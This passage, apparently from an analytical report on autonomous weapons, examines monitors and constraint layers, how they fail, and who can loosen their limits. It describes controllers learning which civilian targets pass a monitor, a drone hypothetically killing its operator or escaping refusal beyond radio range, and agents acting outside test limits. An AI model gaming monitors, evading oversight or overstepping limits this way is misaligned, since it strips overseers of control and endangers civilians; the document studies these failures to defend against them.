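The remedy is to judge all the looks together. Suppose a soldier passes each look 95% of the time and a civilian 2% of the time. A pass is then 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 times as likely for a soldier as for a civilian, and a failure is 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05, times as likely. The monitor can multiply these ratios over every look so far and allow an attack only if the product *R* is at least 1,000. Passing the first two looks is enough, and a soldier does so 90% of the time. One pass after nineteen failures leaves *R* close to zero.

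This rule works even if the planner decides when to stop looking. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a civilian's *R* ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however many times the planner looks. That is much lower than 33%, but in a town with 3,000 civilians it could still mean three wrongly approved attacks on average.

The monitor has to count every look, including those the planner would score higher by discarding. It also needs the right probabilities for each look given the earlier ones. If a tarpaulin causes a false camera reading once, it will probably do so again, and a monitor that treats the second pass as independent evidence will make *R* far too large.

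A planner can influence the evidence in ways that are harder to correct. If the monitor counts civilians with a camera, the planner can get more attacks approved by scheduling them for midday in summer, when people stay indoors. Designers can prevent this by letting the monitor choose when and from where to look, though this takes more time and fuel. They have less control over how people react to the drone. If it flies low over a market and everybody runs, a classifier that associates running with fighters may score them all as more suspicious, even though the drone caused them to run.

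### What agents learn behind a safety layer

A controller that trains behind a constraint layer adapts to it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured this adaptation in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 settings. The agents learned either to balance a pendulum or to dock one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions. To dock, a spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of the other at less than 0.2 metres per second, and a safety layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer.

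Some agents trained with the layer and others without it. In some settings, the team subtracted points whenever the layer intervened. After training, the team tested every agent 100 times with the layer on and 100 times with it off. These are the success rates for agents trained with one common learning algorithm, PPO, and a layer that simulates its fallback in flight:

| Task | Interventions penalized in training | Success with the layer | Success without it |
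|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In 2D docking, the agents clearly depended on the layer, and penalizing interventions reduced the dependence without removing it. The pendulum agents and the penalized 3D agents showed no such drop. Each row covers only ten trained agents, and Hamilton and colleagues note that different random seeds would probably have changed which agents became dependent. They conclude that training with a layer always carries the risk of dependence.

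How much an agent depends on the layer varies a good deal with the details of its training. When the team recorded the layer's corrected action in the training data in place of the agent's own, the PPO pendulum agents did badly without the layer, keeping the pendulum within its limits for about 65 steps on average instead of the full 200. But 2D docking agents trained with a Simplex layer whose safe set the designers had defined in advance performed about the same when the layer was removed. Their success rate went from 85% to 83% if they had trained without penalties, and from 88% to 89% if they had trained with them.

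"Success" here means docking, whether or not the agent obeys the speed limit on the way. With the constraint layer on, the agents trained without penalties needed about 242 interventions in an average run of 349 steps. With it off, they broke the limits about 155 times in 230 steps and usually still docked. The agents trained with penalties averaged about one intervention or violation per run. If a monitor fails once in every thousand times it is needed, the unpenalized agents would encounter a failure about every four runs, and the penalized agents about every 900.

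These experiments measure how much the agents depend on the constraint layer. They don't test whether agents would try to defeat it, because the agents had no way to switch it off and received no reward for getting around it.

### Why dependence develops, and how to reduce it

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, explain how a controller can come to depend on its safety filter. Their simulated robots cross a small arena while a filter prevents collisions. When a robot proposes to drive into an obstacle, the filter substitutes a safe action, and the learning algorithm credits the good result to the dangerous proposal. The filter also keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the robots don't learn how to handle them. In the hardest setting, robots trained this way collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed.

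The group then trained robots only on actions that the filter had allowed or substituted, and had them imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions. Without the filter, robots that could sense only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, while robots that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on the collision probability for a simple kind of robot, but it holds only if the artificial situations cover those the robots will actually meet, which an army can be much less sure of than a laboratory can.

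An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, trained pendulum controllers on the safe actions that a constraint layer had substituted for their unsafe proposals. In all 1,000 test runs, these controllers eventually proposed an action from which the fallback might not have recovered, after about 15 steps on average. When the team instead kept the dangerous proposals in the training data and attached a large penalty to them, the controllers proposed no such action in any of the 1,000 runs. The two teams used different learning algorithms, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Both remedies also give the controller information about dangerous actions that is missing from filtered training data.

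Phan and colleagues also retrained a controller during operation. Whenever the fallback was driving their simulated rover, the software calculated what the neural network's command would have done and trained the network on the result. After about 71,000 updates, the number of test runs that needed an intervention fell from 100 to 8 out of 1,000, and the number in which the rover reached its target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, which made the task easier.

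In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) likewise use a safety controller's interventions as training data, but change the original controller as little as possible to preserve its performance. They report that the method works in simulated driving even when the safety controller has only an approximate model of the car.

If the constraint layer will always be present, the controller's dependence on it may be worth accepting. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had four-legged robots compete to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots that had trained with a safety filter won 76.5% of their simulated matches. Adding the same filter to robots that had trained without one improved their safety by up to 22 percentage points, but they won little more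 often because they kept proposing unsafe moves that the filter had to interrupt. *FAITH* (2026) similarly reports lower scores and slightly worse safety when the controller had not trained through its filter.

Wu and colleagues prove that filtering out a player's unsafe moves need not make the player easier to exploit, but the proof requires perfect filters and an opponent that also keeps to safe moves. In their simulated matches, robots trained with the filter still broke a safety rule 10% of the time. These robots were still hard to beat when their opponents had no filters, which is encouraging because enemies will not agree to use them.

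### Fewer interventions can mislead

Penalizing interventions makes sense when the limit is a wall or a maximum speed, because avoiding an intervention is then nearly the same as avoiding the danger. With a target test, a controller can trigger fewer interventions without causing less harm. Suppose a controller wrongly proposes attacks on 100 civilian vehicles, and the monitor blocks 98 and misses two. Designers then train the controller to avoid refusals, and it learns roughly which vehicles the monitor lets through. It now wrongly proposes ten attacks, and the monitor blocks eight but misses the same two.

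The number of interventions has fallen by 92%, but the number of wrongful attacks hasn't changed. With more training, the controller might find other civilian vehicles that pass the monitor's check. Designers can guard against this by testing the controller and monitor together on scenes with known right answers, and by counting wrongful attacks instead of interventions. They should also keep those scenes out of the training data.

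### The rogue-drone thought experiment

The best-known story of a weapon getting around its limits comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who spoke at a London conference in May 2023. He described a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator could forbid individual strikes. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator's refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalized killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

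Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. The story therefore isn't evidence of how any actual drone behaves.

The drone argument has something in common with the blocked emergency calls, because each new limit moves the harm to the next unprotected thing. But it assumes that the drone may attack anything its rules don't forbid. A monitor that permits attacks only on listed types of target inside a marked zone would block the strikes on both the operator and the tower, without anyone having to foresee them. Arkin's governor has a rule of this kind, since it refuses any attack that no active obligation calls for.

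A planner could also avoid refusal in a less dramatic way that would be harder to stop. If a drone continues its attack after losing its radio link, the planner could score more points by flying it behind a hill, where no refusal can reach it. The drone would still attack only its assigned target and stay inside its zone. Designers could prevent this by requiring the drone to abort when the link fails, but some armies choose the opposite rule because aborting puts them at a military disadvantage. The general worry is not purely hypothetical. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated AI agents had acted outside the limits of their test.

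### The case for the premise and the case against it

Defenders of constraint layers have their strongest case with a narrow weapon. Suppose an optimizing controller runs a ship's missile defence for six hours at sea. It may fire only at fast objects approaching the ship, and it decides only which interceptor to launch and when. People can list nearly everything such a weapon might damage, set a limit for each item, and have the monitor refuse whatever the list doesn't cover. The controller has little scope to find unexpected strategies, and if the safe set is sound, the system stays inside it however hard the controller optimizes. Oh and colleagues' theorem suggests that, with a good enough filter, the constrained defence can perform as well as any other safe one. Protecting ships and bases from missiles is also a large part of what armed forces want from autonomy.

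Critics can reply that a few fixed rules already do that job fairly well. Armed forces want planners for broader objectives, such as keeping a port open for a month, where the larger number of options makes the limits less effective. Suppose that one permitted plan in a hundred would horrify the commander, and that these plans score highest because they exploit something no limit protects. A planner that compares ten plans has about a 10% chance of finding and choosing such a plan, and one that compares 300 has about a 95% chance. Under these assumptions, a more capable planner is more dangerous, even if the monitor enforces every limit without error.

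The experiments provide little evidence against this objection. In nearly all of them, the limits directly prohibited what the researchers wanted to avoid, which was hitting a wall, exceeding a speed or angle, or colliding. The port planner's limits would only approximate what the commander cares about, and none of these experiments measured the harm that such limits fail to cover. Premise 4 is therefore reasonable for the ship's defence but has little support for the planner.

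## Who can loosen the limits

Even if a planner cannot find a way around a limit, somebody may change it. Premise 5 of the argument for constraint layers is that nobody changes the limits outside the procedure that set them. An enemy might try to change them by hacking the weapon, but the people best placed to loosen a limit are on the weapon's own side, from the operator at the console to the government that wrote the rules.

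### The steam engine comparison

The philosopher Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, thinks the name "ethical governor" is dangerously misleading. In his view, Arkin's design overlooks a clash of interests that the governor on a steam engine never faced, and this clash makes effective control impossible. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A governor keeps a machine within its limits only if the people who own and run the machine want it to.
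2. The owner of a steam engine does want this, because an engine that runs too fast may wreck itself.
3. An army may gain when an ethical governor fails, because some of the attacks it blocks would help to win the war.
4. The same army commissions the governor, supplies its rules and can change them.

It follows that the army will weaken the governor in the very cases where it would have made a difference.

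The third step is hard to deny. If a limit blocks an attack that the planner scores highly, there is pressure to loosen the limit, and the commander who set the objective will often feel that pressure too. But the second step gives the owners of steam engines too much credit. Crews on American steamboats in the nineteenth century sometimes weighted down their safety valves to go faster, even though a burst boiler could have killed them. In 1852 Congress required a second valve in a locked enclosure. The crews' behaviour supports Matthias's suspicion of operators, but the locked valve is evidence against the first step, because an outside authority can make a limit work against the operator's wishes.

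Suppose a commander would gain *G* by loosening a limit, and that this would cause harm *H*. Let *s* be the share of the harm that falls on people the commander wants to protect, *q* the chance that somebody with the power to punish finds out, and *K* the penalty. A commander who weighs only these things will loosen the limit if

*G* > *sH* + *qK*.

Suppose *G* = 5 and *H* = 20. If the limit stops the weapon from firing on the commander's own troops, *s* might be 0.9. Then *sH* alone is 18, well above *G*, and the commander leaves the limit in place. If the limit protects civilians in an enemy town, a callous commander may have an *s* of zero. With a penalty of 30 and a 10% chance of discovery, the right-hand side is then only 3, so the commander removes the limit. Raising the chance of discovery to 30% brings the right-hand side to 9, which is enough for the commander to keep the limit.

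### Why armies want some limits to hold

Matthias's argument is therefore weakest for limits that protect the army itself. Gallego made a largely military case for caution in his June letter to the defense secretary. He warned that a hastily fielded weapon could kill American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in a country that hosts American forces. The host might then restrict or withdraw the right to use its bases and airspace. He also said an adversary might manipulate a weapon to cause such an incident.

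Militaries also have reason to enforce limits on autonomous weapons for the sake of discipline. Commanders do not want a drone to break a ceasefire they have agreed to, or an automated planner to use ammunition they are saving. Many rules of engagement exist because headquarters wants to decide when the fighting escalates, so it has good reason to enforce them on machines.

These reasons protect some people much better than others. Allied governments can close their airspace or withdraw the use of their bases, but a family in an enemy town has no such leverage. Its safety depends more on law and conscience, which do restrain militaries, but unevenly. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe two incidents that illustrate this in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. In 2006 the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, which inspired the cemetery scenario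 in the tests of the ethical governor. The other incident, recorded on video, shows an Apache helicopter attacking three men who were planting a bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man.

In the first case, an army gave up a valuable target although no machine forced it to. In the second, which Arkin and colleagues regard as a likely breach of the law, the pressure came from an instruction. A governor on that helicopter would have been useful only if the people giving instructions couldn't switch it off.

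### Two keys and a list of boxes to tick

The design by Arkin's group includes a responsibility advisor, a program that requires people to accept responsibility by name before a mission and whenever they override the governor.

Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, which the advisor checks against a central database. The operator then picks a mission that a superior has already approved. The advisor shows each obligation to use force in plain English, followed by related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept the obligations one by one. The advisor does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to authorise the mission.

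Arkin and colleagues tested the program by having an experimenter play a newcomer who logs on and plans a mission. It displayed the right obligations and prohibitions, but this doesn't show that operators who read them behave any better. The group said it was still running experiments to find out. Operators may also pay less attention to the tenth box than to the first.

During the mission, an operator acting alone can override the governor to stop an attack immediately. Overriding it to permit an attack it has refused takes two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off each rule the attack would break. The system then reports the override to higher authorities, and the design also calls for a message to lawyers in the American military and to international authorities.

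This asymmetry is sensible, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken shot. But the logic that combines the governor's decision with the operator's is oddly risky:

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Weapon can fire |
| Permission to fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
| Permission to fire | On | Weapon cannot fire |

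The override reverses the governor's output. Suppose the operator switches it on to stop an attack that the governor has allowed. If a child then walks into view and the governor withdraws permission while the override is still on, the weapon goes from "cannot fire" to "can fire". The two-key procedure ought to catch this, but two separate switches, one that can only stop the weapon and one that can only release it, would be safer.

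The second key also adds less protection when the operator's superior holds it. If two people would each wrongly approve one override in ten, and they decide independently, both will wrongly approve only one in a hundred. But if the superior wants the attack and the operator tends to obey, the rate is much closer to one in ten. A lawyer outside the unit would be a better choice to hold the second key.

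Arkin and colleagues advise against using the override to permit forbidden attacks and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Omitting it would answer part of Matthias's objection, but only for limits that nobody can loosen in another way.

### From a two to a five

A commander can also loosen the limits through the governor's necessity table. Raising the target's rating from 2 to 5 is enough to allow a strike on the convoy beside the apartment building, because the table permits high collateral damage at 5. The commander doesn't have to override the governor or change its code.

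The two-key rule guards against firing when the damage test fails. If someone raises the rating, the test passes, so no override is needed or reported, and the log records the attack as having followed the rules.

The commander may also be right. If intelligence shows that the convoy is carrying rockets meant for a crowded station, its importance has risen, and a governor that kept the old rating would apply the proportionality rule badly. Designers therefore can't simply freeze the rating. But a commander may raise it because of honest reassessment, wishful thinking or deliberate abuse, and the governor has no way to detect which.

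Arkin and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Michael Walzer a list of ways in which people treat the laws of war. Some people follow them whatever the consequences, and others break them only when catastrophe is imminent. Respect for the laws can also erode slowly, as the urgency of the cause makes the enemy's rights seem to matter less and less. The two-key override is designed for imminent catastrophe. The necessity rating is open to slow erosion, because each commander can round it up slightly after a bad week without anyone making a dramatic decision.

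Matthias complains that the governor confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. The rating, for example, puts a legal judgement about proportionality among the ordinary settings of a mission. He also thinks the idea of a governor leaves out conscience and dissent. A soldier told to rate every truck a 5 can object or complain to a lawyer, but the governor uses the number it is given.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

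American policy also lets the people who use the weapon set important limits. Under the 2023 text of the Department of Defense's directive, a weapon must stop or request input from the operator if it can't keep to the period and area that its commander and operator intended. This rule constrains the machine but barely constrains the commander. An intended operation of six hours over a trench line would satisfy it, and one of thirty days over a whole coast might too.

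The directive relies on approvals to control a weapon's general design. Unless an exemption applies, such as the one for supervised missile defence, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stop or ask, that its design accounts for risks to people who aren't targets, and that it is protected against tampering.

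The port planner that destroys trucks inland would need this review, unlike the fixed-rule battery. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings also requires a new review if it takes the weapon outside what the officials approved. Somebody has to decide which changes are substantial, which is hard when engineers retrain a controller every night.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Any of the four officials who conduct reviews may ask for the waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The criticism is fair, although the directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and a design that can stop or seek operator input still apply. The waiver removes the senior review and its checklist, so nobody has to convince a senior official that the weapon meets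 those requirements. The waiver clause also sets no expiry date.

It is hard to know how well the review works. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review or the department had waived it, and that it was unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through. If none has, the review may be deterring bad proposals or may be having no effect.

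Little more than policy keeps some weapons from full autonomy. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The 2023 directive forbids commanders in the field from using such a weapon outside the exempt categories without senior approval. But if the policy changed, the drones could become autonomous weapons without any new engineering.

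### Faster fielding in 2026

The policy is changing. In its June order, the White House blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The order's 90-day deadline for a new version of Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September. CSIS notes that the order also puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Yearly revision makes sense for a fast-moving technology and could tighten a limit as easily as loosen it, but it also gives anyone who finds a limit inconvenient a regular opportunity to remove it.

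The order still requires military AI to be reliable, "steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. It also keeps commanders accountable and orders work on common testing methods. But part of the policy goes into a classified annex, which strengthens Matthias's worry that experiments with "moral" robots will produce rules for the battlefield without public scrutiny.

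The Pentagon is reorganising at the same time. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star commander, and for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

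A single headquarters could set common standards for logs, geofences and overrides, which would be better than each drone programme following its own practices. But the mission statement Vincent quotes is about building unmanned forces rapidly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange". If the command's leaders are promoted for fielding drones, they should not also decide when a drone's limits are too strict.

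Limits can also weaken without any formal change, when the people building weapons depart from guidelines that are still in place. In October the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) says that, according to officials, the projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage. This doesn't show that any of them was unlawful or unsafe.

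The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a defence bill that would make the rules firmer. According to Arms Control Today, it would write the 2023 review process into law. Weapons would need a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

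The Senate committee's draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check them, but the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon. Arms Control Today wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass Congress.

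### Suppliers that hold a key

If an army has a motive to loosen its own limits, one answer is to let someone else control them. In 2026 the American government fought over this with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

On 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

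The June order then made the government's position a general rule. It requires that no company be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as a command to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The order's text is somewhat narrower because it requires a pattern of conduct, but a company that insisted on such limits in every contract could well meet that test.

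The government has a good argument. Soldiers shouldn't lose their software in the middle of a battle because a company disapproves of the operation, and voters can remove a government but not a supplier. The ban on secret changes also supports Premise 5, since an unannounced update could loosen a limit as well as tighten one. In the supplier's favor, it may gain little from any particular attack and so lack the conflict of interest that worries Matthias. But it has other interests, such as winning the next contract, and outsiders can seldom check how it uses its power.

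A civilian example shows how quickly a supplier can remove a limit. For years DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, programmed its drones not to fly in restricted zones around airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced these barriers in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. American law had not required the barriers, which DJI had introduced voluntarily. The company said the change returned control and final responsibility to the pilot.

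Since the change, the drones can still recognise a restricted zone, but the software only advises pilots not to enter it. Most pilots have good reasons to follow the advice, including fines and the possible loss of an expensive drone. However, the software no longer stops a reckless pilot, and the people under the flight path had no say in the decision.

### Geneva and the word "negotiate"

A treaty could make limits harder for any one government to drop. The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons recommended in 2023 that states, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Its 2025 draft text kept the limits on targets, time and area, which are the three things a constraint layer is best at enforcing, but it set no figures for them. A limit could therefore be thirty days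 within 60 kilometres of a port or three years across the whole Baltic. Each government would choose its own figures, subject to the laws of war.

The Geneva conference in November had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed talks on a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, it was changed to a plan to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

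The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

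Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement". Løvold, who sides with the critics, thinks that states wanting binding rules must now seek them elsewhere.

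The critics read the text more accurately, because the agreement doesn't commit anybody to any limit. The clash of interests that Matthias describes also arises among governments, since the states with the most to lose from a limit can veto it. States avoided that problem by negotiating the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the consensus process, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined them. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way might still influence the two countries through allies that had signed it, as Gallego describes for bases and airspace.

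### Making limits harder to loosen

Logs are the cheapest remedy, and they raise *q*, the chance of discovery, if they record the right things. A log of overrides would miss the change in a target's rating from 2 to 5. Suppose a commander gives 5% of targets a rating of 5 in the first month and 40% in the sixth. The governor will refuse fewer attacks, and an auditor who counts only refusals will think the planner has improved. The log therefore has to include every setting, who changed it and why.

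The log also has to survive the weapon's destruction. A loitering munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so the ground station should store the settings before launch. To expose tampering, each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that if someone alters an entry, the later codes no longer match. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy, because the unit could otherwise recalculate all the codes. Even then, the log only helps if somebody with the power to act reads it.

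Lawyers can help earlier by reviewing a weapon at its loosest settings instead of its usual ones. If a weapon is lawful with targets rated 2 but its software accepts a 5, the review should cover its use against targets rated 5. A headquarters could also ration the high ratings. A brigade allowed three 5s a month would have to save them for important targets, whereas a commander with no limit has little reason to hold back.

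Statutes are harder to change than directives. At present the deputy secretary's office can approve the directive and waive its review, and a 2023 law requires the department only to tell Congress's defence committees when the directive changes. Under the Senate's draft, only legislation could abolish the review. But Congress can't sensibly fix the acceptable civilian harm for each target, so a statute is better suited to specifying who may change a limit, and how, than to setting the limit itself.

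Hardware can set limits that a commander cannot loosen. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and has a 20-minute battery cannot travel more than 18 kilometres through the air, whatever commands it receives. A small magazine similarly limits the number of attacks. Designers can also store the outer limits in memory that the weapon cannot rewrite. The government that owns the weapon can still order a bigger battery or a different chip, but doing so takes time and leaves purchase records.

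Fixed limits also reduce safety by making faults harder to correct. The 2023 directive requires officials to confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, but the access that lets them repair a faulty monitor also lets them weaken a sound one. A partial solution is to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen, as Arkin did with his overrides. The monitor could let one authorised person shrink the zone or lower the damage limit immediately, but require two digital signatures and a day's delay to increase either. The delay would be a serious handicap if the front moved 20 kilometres overnight, and commanders would ask for an emergency exception.
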